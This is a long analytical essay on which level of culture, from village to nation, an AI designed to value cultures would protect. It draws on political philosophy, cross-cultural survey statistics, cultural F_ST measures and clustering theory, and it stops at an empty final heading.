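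Finally, Booth considers the French settlers whom Britain conquered in 1759. If conquest took away their control, then on Patten's account their culture ended, and today's Québécois can't claim to continue it. Patten doubts that the theory of minority rights needs this continuity. Some versions don't distinguish national minorities from immigrants, and Kymlicka's version relies on immigrants having given up certain claims by leaving home, whatever happened to anyone else centuries ago. Patten also replies that Booth's idea of control focuses too much on the state. A conqueror may have little effect on family life, religion, language or the economy, and nobody made a wholehearted attempt to turn the French of Quebec into English speakers. This is Patten's most convincing reply, and it implies that we can't tell what has happened to a culture just from who governs it.

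### Phillips and the miner's son

In *What makes culture special?* (2017), the political theorist Anne Phillips accepts Patten's picture of how cultures work but doubts that it identifies anything special. She finds it odd that a group's past power to shape its members should help qualify it for protection. She gives the example of a miner's son who goes to university and can no longer connect easily with his parents. The parents can't pass on their ways of thinking to their grandchildren, just as Misael can't pass on his. Yet few people would ask the state to halt the decline of this class culture.

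Phillips's other example is a family that moves abroad for work and finds that its children reject arranged marriage. The parents have lost control over the upbringing of the next generation. She grants that they have suffered a cultural loss, but doubts that fairness requires anyone to reverse it.

Patten says he singles out cultures because some commitments are more central to people's lives than others, harder to negotiate away, or more closely tied to whether others respect the people who hold them. In *Equal Recognition: A Reply to Four Critics* (Patten 2015), he places cultural commitments between religious ones, which deserve more weight, and ordinary tastes, which deserve less. Phillips replies that, on this argument, Deaf culture would qualify as easily as Machiguenga culture. She would treat Misael's loss as distinct only because of a history of dispossession or subordination that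 still shapes inequalities.

Patten has since answered the symposium in which her essay appeared, in *Liberalism, culture, and recognition* (2018), but their dispute is about minority rights. An AI faces the more basic difficulty of deciding which groups count as cultures. Miners' children who grow up around the same pit share formative conditions that outsiders lack, so the definition seems to make them a culture too, and one that can cut across regions and nations. An AI that protected every line of transmission would have a reason to discourage the miner's son from going to university. If the designer excludes classes and occupations, the reason for doing so has to come from outside the definition. Phillips's appeal to past injustice could justify helping the Machiguenga, but only to repair a wrong done to people, so it would not protect a culture that had suffered no such wrong.

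### Lineages at every level

Villages, regions and nations all bring people up. Patten accepts that one person can have several cultures at once, such as Western, American, Californian and northern Californian.

When one culture contains another, the test is easier to pass at the coarser level. Every member of the smaller culture is also a member of the larger one, so if Vallader speakers in Scuol control their children's upbringing, Swiss people control it too. But Swiss people would still control it if teachers from Zurich took over the school from the Vallader speakers. At the coarsest level, human civilization continues as long as people bring up children. Patten's account therefore reduces lock-in at fine levels, but continuity at coarse levels still requires almost nothing.

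His own example of a culture that branches has the same consequence. The French and French-Canadian cultures of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, although they had diverged. If an AI's only goal in 1600 had been to ensure that French culture had a continuation, it could have let either branch die.

Whether a culture continues through a merger can depend on the level at which it is defined. Suppose speakers of Puter and Vallader, two idioms of Romansh, combine their schools, with each group providing half the staff and half the pupils. Under Patten's general definition, neither group controls the new schools, because neither holds most of the key positions or supplies most of the pupils. The lineages of both idioms have therefore weakened, but at the level of Romansh the same people are still in charge.

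Patten gives three reasons why his account doesn't lead to an unlimited number of cultures. One is that families and local institutions often act as "conduits" for a broader process. Parents take part in a wider conversation about how to raise children, so there may be one process with millions of points of application instead of millions of separate processes. This could mean that many villages don't count as separate cultures. But a national school system may also be a conduit for ideas about education that circulate among many countries, so the same argument could count against treating nations as separate cultures.

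He also says that a shared institution can treat people differently without dividing them into separate cultures. If the same schools teach boys and girls to play different roles, the result is one gendered culture, not two. This helps us decide whether men and women have separate cultures, but not whether villages and nations do, because they have different institutions as well as shared ones.

The remaining limit is that an institution must affect people enough to matter morally. How much is enough depends on why one cares about cultures, and Patten concludes that what counts as a culture "is not a freestanding fact of social reality" but partly depends on the questions people want to answer. A designer therefore can't use the account to choose a level without first having a reason for valuing cultures.

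### A national curriculum with local teachers

Suppose a national ministry, staffed mostly by officials from German-speaking Switzerland, writes the curriculum for the school in Scuol, and teachers from the village teach it to the village's children. Who controls the children's upbringing?

In a review of Patten's book *Equal Recognition*, Weinstock (2016) argues that modern states create the main formative conditions through their control of schools and curricula, so an account that rests on those conditions will favour nations, including minority nations such as Quebec. He would probably point to the ministry here. Patten already offers an answer in his reply to Booth, where he treats the state as only one of several influences. Under his test, it also matters who fills the school, which favours the village.

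The answer changes with the details of the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Does Vallader culture continue through the school? | Does Swiss culture? |
|---|---|---|
| Village teachers interpret the national curriculum | Yes | Yes |
| Village teachers read out scripted national lessons | Yes if one counts teachers and pupils, doubtful if the teachers are only conduits | Yes |
| Teachers from Zurich teach village children | Unclear | Yes |
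| Village children attend a school in Zurich | No | Yes |

When lessons are scripted, two parts of Patten's account conflict. Villagers hold most of the positions, so they seem to be in control, but they may only be passing on what the ministry decided. On a sensible reading, control depends on how much the teachers can change. If they can tell the story of the fox and the crow in Vallader, or skip a chapter that makes no sense in the valley, they are shaping the children's upbringing. But if an inspector punishes every departure from the script, the number of local teachers is little evidence of who is in control.

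The example of the teachers from Zurich shows a problem with the phrase "and/or". Under the 2011 wording, a culture can control a school just because most of the pupils come from it. By that standard, a minority would control a state boarding school that took its children from their families, as long as those children made up most of the pupils. Patten clearly doesn't intend this, because he describes such schools as a brutal attempt to extinguish a culture. His 2013 version is better because it makes control depend on both who takes part and who holds authority, each as a matter of degree. The pupils still count, but they can't outweigh everyone who has power over them.

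School also takes up only part of a child's day. Even if the ministry controls every lesson, Vallader culture may continue through families, the church and friendships, as French culture did in Quebec under British rule. So the most defensible answer is that Swiss culture continues in all four arrangements, and Vallader culture continues to the extent that villagers keep authority in the school and elsewhere.

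### What an AI would have to observe

Patten treats identifying cultures and judging how well they are doing as empirical problems. An AI would have to find out who holds authority in each institution, who takes part, how those people were brought up, and how separate the process is from the upbringing of outsiders. It would also have to know how strongly each institution shapes people. Patten doesn't say how much weight to give each institution, and the conclusion can depend on those weights.

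Suppose villagers fully control family and church life, have half the control of the school and have none of the media. If family and church make up 50% of a child's formation, the school 30% and the media 20%, villagers control 65% of it. If the media make up 50%, family and church 30% and the school 20%, they control only 40%. An AI that required a majority would conclude from the same observations that the culture was continuing in the first case and failing in the second.

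The AI couldn't avoid this work by asking people which culture they belong to. Patten separates culture from identity and cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's argument that Americans identify more strongly with cultural groups even as those groups stop being distinct cultures. A survey could therefore show a culture growing while its members lost control over their children's upbringing.

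Influence is also often indirect. A family in Scuol that owns no television still has neighbours who watch it, and their habits affect the children. Teachers' birthplaces and the language of lessons are fairly easy to record, but much of a child's upbringing happens in private. To apply the test with any confidence, the AI would have to know a great deal about what parents do at home, and a village might reasonably decide that protection does not justify this.

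## What level would an AI adopt if nobody chose one?

If nobody chose a level of culture for an AI to value, it would probably protect national cultures. Developers train and test AI systems on examples labelled by culture, and in much recent research the labels are names of countries. An AI can only protect a culture it can tell apart from others, so these labels would influence which cultural losses it noticed.

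The researchers who use these labels mostly want chatbots to know local customs or answer questions as local people would, rather than help preserve cultures. But a developer who wanted an AI to value cultures would probably start with the same data.

### Why researchers use countries

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), Khanuja, Liu and colleagues tried to make language models write stories that fit a particular culture. They started with a collection of statements about everyday life in more than 240 countries and regions, and kept only the 22 places with at least 500 statements. Switzerland isn't among them, so the filtered dataset would cover neither the country nor the village of the woman in Scuol.

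They say that using countries "was pragmatic given available datasets" and that it flattens the variety inside each country. Their method would also work for regions, communities or language groups, if somebody collected the data.

The method splits a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as olive oil. They rank the features by how much each one reveals about the country a statement describes:

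I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a)P(c))]

Here A is how strongly the feature responds and C is the country. The result is zero if the feature's response doesn't help predict the country. Averaging the most informative features over all of a country's statements gives a profile, and the model is then pushed towards that profile as it writes.

Both steps favour the country over other levels. If a religion were equally common in all 22 places, its feature would score zero and drop out, so the method tends to miss cultures that span countries. The averaging then merges the regional cultures within each country.

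The model had learned distinctions at several levels. Khanuja and colleagues found a feature for olives that Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share, and one for tea that responds to 18 of the 22 places. Pushing the model towards Japan also moved it closer to South Korea and China. These were small models, and larger ones presumably represent many finer groups. So the developer's data may limit the choice of level more than the AI's knowledge does.

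The list of 22 also mixes levels by including England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate entries, which affects what counts as treating cultures equally. When a prompt named no culture, 33.1% of one model's responses were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. Khanuja and colleagues compare this with an even split, in which each entry would get about 4.5%. That split would give the United Kingdom and two of its parts a combined 13.6%, three times India's share.

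### Describing smaller groups within a country

In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models match a group's survey answers less closely as the description of the group becomes more specific. They named a country and added one to four attributes from gender, education, marital status, and urban or rural residence. A description could be as broad as "a German man" or as narrow as "a rural, married, college-educated German man". They then asked the model questions from international surveys and compared its answers with those of real respondents who fit the description. A perfect match would score 100.

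They also trained the model to respond better to these attributes. The training changes one attribute at a time, such as from rural to urban, and teaches the model to shift its answers as much as real respondents' answers shift. It also ties each answer to the one they gave most often. The table shows the average scores for 14 countries.

| Attributes added to the country | Llama 3.1 8B before training | After ACE-Align | Gain |
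|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.25 | 85.87 | 4.62 |
| 2 | 81.29 | 85.80 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 80.99 | 85.65 | 4.66 |
| 4 | 80.60 | 85.42 | 4.82 |

Luo and colleagues describe models as unstable when the level of detail varies, but the original model's average score fell by only 0.65 points between one attribute and four. Every method they tested scored lower with four attributes than with one, by about a point at most. Scores varied more between countries. With one attribute, on the same survey, the original model scored 80.46 for Russia and 85.30 for New Zealand. An average can hide errors in particular groups, though, and they also looked for cases where a model exaggerated, understated or reversed an attribute's effect.

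These finer groups are not smaller cultures. Married, college-educated women in rural Germany don't raise the next generation separately from everyone else, so on Patten's account they would hardly count as a culture. Because every description starts with a country, the method also can't represent a church whose members live in several countries.

The attribute that matters most also varies by country. On economic values, gender made the biggest difference in Australia, while in India it was whether people lived in the city or the countryside. A designer who divided every country the same way would therefore miss important groups in some of them.

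Surveys also quickly run short of respondents as groups get more specific. When training the model, Luo and colleagues discard any comparison in which either group has fewer than ten matching respondents. The New Zealand sample has 1,057 people, and each additional yes-or-no attribute halves the average group size. Six attributes would leave about 17 people in each group, and seven would leave about eight. A developer who wanted data on a village like Scuol would have to survey the village itself.

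### Communities between the individual and humanity

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cultural communities are "a necessary intermediate unit" for AI developers, between the individual and humanity as a whole. A single universal standard ignores differences between cultures. Fitting an AI to each person takes a lot of data, and one person's preferences can't determine how to behave towards other people, because that depends on shared expectations.

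This is a good argument for having some middle level, but not for any particular one. Villages, idioms, churches and nations all lie between a person and humanity. The four communities in their dataset, Re3Culture, are China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so the middle level is again the country.

Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people. To decide who belonged to each culture, they considered language, ethnicity, family background and self-identification, as well as nationality and residence. They also sampled people from different regions of China and different ethnic groups in Singapore, which let them see how much variation a single national profile would hide. On one measure of values, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures.

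Developers who can't recruit people often ask a language model to imitate them, which makes small groups even harder to see. Yao and colleagues found that imitated members of a culture varied less than real ones. In Singapore, the imitations matched Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than they matched smaller groups such as Eurasians. The imitations were also usually closer to what people thought their community expected than to what those people valued themselves.

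For a chatbot, this means some inaccurate answers, which a user might notice and correct. An AI that valued cultures and learned about them this way might protect a country's public image of itself. It could also fail to notice a small group's way of life disappearing, because it never had an accurate picture of that group.

Ordinary values questionnaires might not solve this problem. Yao and colleagues asked participants to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations, such as family disputes. A person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So an AI that monitored cultures through such questionnaires could miss changes in how people make decisions.

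### Choosing a level for a purpose

In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) doubt that more data would solve the problem. They compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail at every scale. A developer who finished describing Switzerland would find just as much left to describe in Graubünden, and then in Scuol. They conclude that developers should choose a specific cultural context, limited to what the system is for.

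The comparison exaggerates a little, since a village has a finite number of people and customs. But the argument holds as long as the detail doesn't become simple at any level, and that seems right.

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) shows how an AI could choose a context for each request. The researchers work at Google Research and propose a way to test models, not rules for how Google's models should behave. One ability they would test is "cultural scoping", working out which group a question is about. If someone asks about a typical Christian wedding in Kerala, the model should answer for a group defined by both region and religion. If someone asks about breakfast in India, it should cover the whole country but mention that people in the north and south eat different things. If the question gives no clue about the group,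 the model should acknowledge the ambiguity.

This is more flexible than a fixed list of countries. Dev and colleagues developed their categories mainly by thinking about geographical cultures, but they expect the categories to work for religions and language groups too. They leave open which cultural context a model should follow, and when. They warn that a test which rewards following a community's dominant norms could reinforce an oppressive status quo.

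Both proposals suit an AI that is helping somebody. If a woman in Scuol asks for help writing a speech for a village festival, her request makes the village the relevant level. But an AI that values cultures for their own sake would often have no request to guide it, so the designer would still have to choose a level.

### What a comparison between countries misses

The level also determines whether anyone notices that AI is making people more alike. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States who had each lived in only one country. Each participant wrote short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a short request to their boss for leave. GPT-4o gave suggestions to 65 of them, chosen at random, as they typed.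 The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

Agarwal and colleagues then used software to measure how similar the 472 pieces were. The suggestions made people's writing more alike within each country and made Indians write more like Americans. On average, about half of the text that Indians wrote with AI came from the suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans.

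The study therefore found a loss of variety both between countries and within them. The loss within India is harder to interpret because the analysis treats the Indian participants as one culture, although they listed 18 languages between them. The participants' writing may have become more alike because individuals lost their personal styles, or because people from different language communities lost regional ones.

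*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared texts rather than countries. It looked at Reddit stories, local American news articles and computer science abstracts, and measured how much the complexity of the writing varied within each group. After ChatGPT's release, the variation fell in all three, though the abstracts had already been growing more alike. Greater use of AI predicted the later changes in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news.

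In the same study, three language models polished texts that people had written. The variation in complexity fell by 21–50%, although the meaning changed little. The models are now several generations old. The study measures differences between texts, so it can't show which cultures, if any, became more alike.

AI could also reduce differences between social classes. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) cites evidence that college essays written by language models mostly reflect affluent groups and vary less within each group.

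A comparison between countries would miss many of these losses. If we measure some trait on a scale, its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between countries + average variance within countries

Suppose two countries each have two regions of equal size. The regions score 2 and 6 in the first country, and 5 and 9 in the second, so the national averages are 4 and 7. The total variance is 6.25, of which 2.25 lies between the countries and 4 within them. If everyone adopts their own country's average, the differences within each country disappear, and with them 64% of the total variance. But the national averages are still 4 and 7, so an AI that compared only countries would not detect any change.

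*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writing assistants, in which a shared assistant may make each author easier to understand while reducing the variety of the whole population's language. The developer chooses whether people share an assistant or have personalized ones. A separate assistant for each country would be a compromise between the two, and it might preserve the differences between countries while reducing those within them.

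An AI that valued distinct national cultures, and measured them by their averages, could sometimes count the loss of a minority culture as an improvement. Suppose 80% of a country's people score 2 and the other 20%, a minority, score 6, while everyone in the neighbouring country scores 7. The first country's average is 2.8, which is 4.2 below its neighbour's. If the minority adopts the majority's ways, the average falls to 2 and the gap grows to 5. An AI that only represented national opinion would report the new average, but one that valued the difference between the countries would have a reason to encourage the minority to assimilate.

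Foresters once made a similar mistake. *Culture in the Code* retells the political scientist James Scott's account of eighteenth-century German foresters, who measured forests by their timber and replanted them in neat rows. Timber production rose, but the undergrowth disappeared, along with the animals that lived in it. The damage to the trees themselves took generations to become visible. An AI that measured culture by country could also appear to succeed for a long time while villages like Scuol lost their cultures.

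## Do measurements of cultural variation point to one level?

Measuring culture by country would do little harm if people's values differed mainly between countries. Researchers have tested this with surveys for decades and still disagree. Most of the variation in people's answers lies within countries, yet regions of the same country tend to resemble each other. The level at which people differ most also depends on the trait, so a designer can't choose the level from measurements alone.

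### Variance between and within groups

Suppose four people rate how important it is for children to obey their parents, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Teacher | Farmer | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Italy | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Occupation average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The average of all four answers is 5. The answers are 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from it, so the total variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Each country's average is 1 point from 5, so the variance between countries is 1. Each person is 2 points from their own country's average, so the variance within countries is 4. Nationality therefore accounts for 20% of the variance.

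If we group the same people by occupation, the averages are 3 and 7. The variance between groups is 4, so occupation accounts for 80% of the total variance. An AI given only these four people's nationalities would miss most of the variation among them.

Splitting a group never lowers the share of variance that lies between groups, and it usually raises it. If each of the four people forms a separate group, the share is 100%. A designer who chose the grouping with the highest share would therefore end up protecting individuals instead of cultures.

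### Is national culture real?

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used the framework of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. He scored countries on four values: how far people accept unequal power, how individualistic they are, how much they favour achievement over caring for others (which he called masculinity), and how nervous they are about uncertainty. Across 32 countries and regions, 16–21% of the variation in these values lay between countries and 79–84% within them, much like the split in the example.

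These percentages are less precise than they look. Each data point is the average of a sample, such as a class of students, which hides the differences between its members. Nationality probably matters even less among individuals. Taras and colleagues report that it accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in survey answers in Hofstede's original data. On the other hand, Taras and colleagues merged some countries because they had so little data for them. For example, they treated the Arab countries as one unit, so any difference between Egypt and Morocco counted as variation within a country.

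Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, defended the nation as a unit of culture. According to van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, Minkov and Hofstede used answers to 26 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Their software grouped 299 administrative regions in 28 countries into clusters with similar answers. If national borders made no difference to culture, the clusters should have mixed regions from different countries. But in the seven sub-Saharan African countries they studied, 58 of the 64 regions clustered with other regions of their own nation.

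Both findings can be true, because a small difference between averages can reliably distinguish groups even if it is a poor guide to individuals. Suppose the answers in two countries follow bell curves of equal width, and the national averages are one within-country standard deviation apart. Nationality then accounts for 20% of the total variance. If you guessed a person's country from their answer, you would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

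Averaging the answers of 100 people from one region mostly cancels out their individual differences. If regions of the same country had the same true average, you would assign a region to the wrong country about once in 3.5 million attempts. Real regions differ, but even if their true averages varied a fifth as much as individuals do, you would still place about 99% of them correctly. With Hofstede's figure of 4.2% and no regional differences, you would place 58% of people and 98% of regions correctly.

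Minkov and Hofstede's result is good evidence that living in the same country affects people's values. But it doesn't show that the people of a country are alike, because they averaged out individual differences before looking for clusters.

### Regions and ethnic groups

Regional averages can also hide cultural differences within a region. Van Pinxteren gives the example of a country with two ethnic groups, both spread evenly over two administrative regions. Each region would have the same average as the country, however different the two groups were. The regions would cluster together perfectly, and the clustering would not show that the country contained two cultures.

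He therefore repeated the test with ethnolinguistic groups, using the 2014–2015 round of Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. Respondents identified their group mostly by naming their ethnic community or tribe. In 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 of 187 groups (67%) clustered with other groups from their own country, compared with over 90% of regions in the earlier test.

Countries differ widely around that average. In each of ten countries, including Botswana, Liberia and Senegal, all the groups in the data clustered together. But Uganda's 14 groups fell into nine different clusters or subclusters, and Zambia's four groups were each in a different one. The Ewe live on both sides of the border between Ghana and Togo. Those in Ghana clustered with three other Ghanaian groups, the Akan, Dagomba and Ga, while those in Togo clustered with two other Togolese groups and with the Adja and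 Fon of Benin. An AI that used nations would place the Ghanaian Ewe roughly correctly but misplace the Togolese Ewe, and one that treated all Ewe as a single culture would miss the effect of the border.

Afrobarometer mainly asks about democracy and government, and van Pinxteren had to select questions that correlated with broader cultural values. People who live under the same government may answer such questions similarly even if their family lives and customs are very different. So 67% could overstate how national these groups' cultures are. He also had to leave out groups with fewer than 50 respondents, which a national average hides most easily.

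Regions do sometimes work as cultural units. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?*, a counterpart to *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, used answers from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions. It tested whether regions, like nations, differ along a scale from individualism to collectivism, and whether these differences have similar causes, such as differences in wealth. The Russian regions met both conditions. More than one level of culture can meet them, though, so the result doesn't show that regions are better units than nations.

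### A measure from genetics

Cultural F_ST, or the cultural fixation index, measures differences between many kinds of group on one scale. Geneticists use F_ST to measure how far the frequencies of gene variants in separate populations differ from what they would be if everyone mated at random. As *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains, the cultural version compares real groups with an imaginary population in which people learn from each other regardless of group.

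In both cases F_ST is the share of the variance that lies between groups. For a trait that people either have or lack, and groups of equal size, the formula is

F_ST = (variance of p between groups) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

where p is the proportion of a group that has the trait and p̄ is the average of those proportions. If 60% of people in one valley and 40% in the next favour strict parents, F_ST is 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04. If 95% of people in one valley and 5% in the other speak Romansh at home, it is 0.81. A value of 0 means that the groups have the trait equally often, and 1 means that everyone in one group has it and nobody in the other does.

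In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) used this measure to compare cultural with genetic differences between neighbouring groups. They wanted to know whether competition between large groups could have shaped human cooperation, and concluded that selection on such groups is more plausible for culture than for genes. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) applied the measure to the World Values Survey to estimate how culturally distant other societies are from the United States and China.

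*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) comes closer to the question because it measures nested groups, though neither study was looking for the right level. Handley and Mathew asked 759 people in northern Kenya about 49 social norms, on subjects such as crime, family life and cattle raids. The people came from four ethnic groups of herders (the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana) and nine clans within those groups. The Turkana also have territorial sections, which hold grazing rights in particular areas. The table shows the results beside the figures that Handley and Mathew report from Muthukrishna and colleagues.

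| Groups compared | Cultural F_ST |
|---|---|
| Clans or territorial sections within a Kenyan ethnic group | 0.002–0.058 |
| Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087–0.215 |
| Groups within a country, World Values Survey | up to 0.12 |
| The United States or China and other countries | 0.10–0.20 |

The Kenyan figures are the best evidence here that measurements can single out a level. Even the most similar pair of ethnic groups differs more than the most different pair of clans or sections, so an AI that had to choose between clans and ethnic groups would have a clear reason to call the ethnic groups distinct cultures. The World Values Survey data show no such gap, because some groups within a country differ as much as some pairs of countries.

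However, cultural difference in Kenya was also strongly correlated with geographic distance (0.93). If customs change gradually across a region, two groups that live far apart will have a high F_ST even if there is no sharp border between them. The gap between clans and ethnic groups might then partly reflect how far apart the samples were. Researchers would need samples from many places in between to tell a gradual change from a border.

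### Does anything separate people better than nationality?

Occupation explains some values better than nationality does. Using only seven occupational categories, from workers to top managers, Taras and colleagues found that occupation accounted for about half of the variation in attitudes to unequal power. It also accounted for more of the variation in individualism than nationality did. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

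For masculinity, whether occupation or nationality ranks higher depends on the statistic used. Nationality accounted for 18.5% of the variation and occupation for 12.8%, but nationality had 32 categories, which tends to raise its share. A statistic that adjusts for the number of groups and the amount of data reversed the order, with occupation at 18.3 and nationality at 6.2. The data may also overstate the importance of occupation, because averaging over a sample of students or managers hides how much people within one occupation disagree.

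Gender and age account for little cultural variation. Taras and colleagues found negligible average differences between men and women and between age groups. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, men's and women's answers overlapped by 97% on average, and those of different age groups by 96%.

Religion predicts how culturally similar people are, but not as well as nationality does. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) calculated cultural F_ST for 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared a religion and a similar level of commitment were more alike than people who didn't, even across countries and after the researchers removed questions about overtly religious values. People with little religious commitment also resembled each other across countries. But nationality predicted people's answers better, and Norenzayan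 says in UBC Psychology's *Q&A* about the study that living in different countries went with "much larger cultural differences" than having different religions.

The comparison is harder for ethnic groups. F_ST values among the four Kenyan peoples, who live in one state, are in roughly the same range as those between the United States or China and other countries. But Handley and Mathew asked about norms that matter to herders, while the World Values Survey covers general attitudes, so similar F_ST values may not reflect equally large differences.

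### Different traits vary at different levels

The herders of northern Kenya also show why no single level is likely to be best for every trait. Each of the four peoples has its own language, so language separates them almost completely. But all four trace descent through the father and have clans whose members marry outside the clan. To find variation in that part of family structure, a researcher would have to compare them with a people that traces descent through the mother.

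Religion and politics may spread norms beyond a single ethnic group. The Borana in the study were more willing than the others to help outsiders, and Handley and Mathew connect this with the influence of Islam, which extends far beyond the Borana. People were also unusually willing to share relief food with a hungry stranger or help an injured man on his way to hospital, whatever group the stranger came from. Handley and Mathew consider that this may simply reflect sympathy, or that norms about relief food and hospitals may have spread through the whole nation because the Kenyan state provides both.

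The size of the difference depends on the trait too. Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues, in *Religion and global cultural diversity*, used surveys of 640,110 people in 117 countries. The importance people attach to religion varied 5–10 times as much between countries as the importance they attach to family, politics or work. Religious traits were also the ones that varied most between districts. Much of this variation came from how religious people were, whatever their faith, so a map of the world's religions would leave out a good part of it.

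When a researcher combines many traits into one score, the mix of questions affects which level scores highest. For example, imagine four communes of equal size in Graubünden, one for each combination of Romansh or German with Reformed or Catholic, where everyone in a commune shares its language and church. Grouping the communes by language explains all the variance in language and none in religion, while grouping them by church does the reverse. If a questionnaire has seven questions about religion and three about language, all weighted equally, grouping by church explains 70% of the variance on average. If those numbers are reversed, grouping by language explains 70%.

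White and colleagues guarded against this problem by removing the religious questions, but every questionnaire favours some levels over others. The studies that favour occupation over nationality measured values connected with work. Taras and colleagues expect language, food and traditions to follow different boundaries, and they allow that countries may be the best units for some of these. An AI that relied on their results to protect culture might preserve attitudes to managers quite well but fail to protect a Romansh dialect such as Vallader.

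### The most variable level may not be worth protecting

Even if one level explained most of the variation in every trait, a designer would still need a reason to protect the groups at that level, because some groupings that sort people well are not worth preserving. Taras and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the number of groups, long-term unemployment, corruption and crime rates each produced groups that were more distinct than those based on nationality. Nobody would want an AI to keep societies corrupt to preserve their distinctive values.

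Their results on wealth raise the same difficulty. They found that people fell into about four classes by how individualist they were. These classes largely followed how rich people and their countries were, with poorer people more collectivist. An AI that protected these classes would have a reason to worry when poor people became rich, because that could move them into a different class.

The poor and the unemployed don't seem to be cultures, because they may resemble each other only through living in similar conditions, without having learned anything from one another. Patten's account would exclude many such groups because their members lack a shared upbringing. But that criterion depends on how people came to be similar, which a share of variance doesn't measure.

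An AI that tried to raise the share of variance between countries could also destroy the variety within them, because nationality would account for all of the variance if everyone adopted their national average. A trait that everybody has contributes nothing to F_ST at any level. If all the villages in a valley sing the same songs, a comparison between the villages gives those songs a score of zero, and the score would stay at zero if everyone stopped singing them.

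People's loyalties don't always follow measured similarity either. The Rendille in Handley and Mathew's study resembled other Rendille more than they resembled the Samburu, yet they were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan. The Rendille are a small people and depend on friendly relations with their stronger neighbours. If an AI weakened that alliance to keep Rendille customs distinct, it would be putting distinctness ahead of cooperation that the Rendille have good reason to want.

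Measurements are more useful once a designer has decided what to value. A designer who cares about languages can use F_ST to find out whether they differ by valley, region or country. Doing the same for marriage customs may give a different answer. Measurements can also expose a bad choice of units, such as treating all of Kenya as one culture.

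## Could an algorithm find the right level?

A designer who doesn't want to choose a level could leave the choice to a clustering algorithm, a program that groups things by similarity. The designer would supply the distance between each pair of communities, such as how much their speech differs, and the algorithm would return a list of cultures. The algorithm can find good candidates, but somebody still has to choose the number or rule it uses to settle on one level.

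Suppose six villages lie on a single scale of dialect, at 0, 1, 16, 17, 117 and 118, and the distance between two villages is the difference between their positions. A simple method called single linkage joins any two villages whose distance is within a permitted gap. Villages that are further apart still end up in the same group if a chain of short steps connects them. As the permitted gap grows, the groups merge:

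| Permitted gap | Groups |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Six separate villages |
| 1 to 15 | Three pairs |
| 15 to 100 | A group of four and a pair |
| 100 or more | One group |

This case is easy because the groups nest and the gaps between them are large, but it is still unclear whether there are two cultures here or three.

### Kleinberg's theorem

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) that no method of dividing things into groups can satisfy three particular conditions at once, though each seems reasonable.

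Scale invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups. It shouldn't matter whether linguists count differences per hundred words or per thousand. Richness means that every possible grouping results from some set of distances. For six villages, a rich method can produce any of the 203 possible groupings. Consistency means that the groups stay the same if distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow.

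The proof starts with richness, which guarantees that some set of distances makes the method put every village in a group of its own. Since no two villages share a group, consistency lets us increase any of these distances and still get six separate villages. Now take a set of distances for which the method returns three pairs, and multiply them all by a number large enough that each exceeds the corresponding distance in the first set. The result must still be three pairs by scale invariance, but six separate villages by consistency, so no method can meet all three conditions.

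A designer wouldn't gain much by ruling out only the grouping that makes every village a separate culture, even if nobody wants that grouping. Kleinberg also proved, more generally, that if a method satisfies scale invariance and consistency and returns a grouping for some distances, it can't return a finer version of that grouping for any others. Such a method might be able to divide Romansh speakers into five idioms, or to treat them as a single group, but no single method could do both, even for different distances. Choosing the method would therefore mean choosing between those two levels before looking at any data.

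Methods do exist that satisfy any two of the conditions. Single linkage is one if the designer adds a suitable rule for when to stop joining villages:

- Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness, and the designer has to choose the number of cultures.
- Stopping at a fixed gap violates scale invariance, and the designer has to choose the gap.
- Stopping at a fixed share of the largest distance violates consistency. If the share is 10%, the permitted gap for the six villages is 11.8, which gives three pairs. But if the last pair moves to 217 and 218, the permitted gap rises to 21.8 and the first four villages merge, although nothing about them has changed.

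### Scoring groupings instead of choosing one

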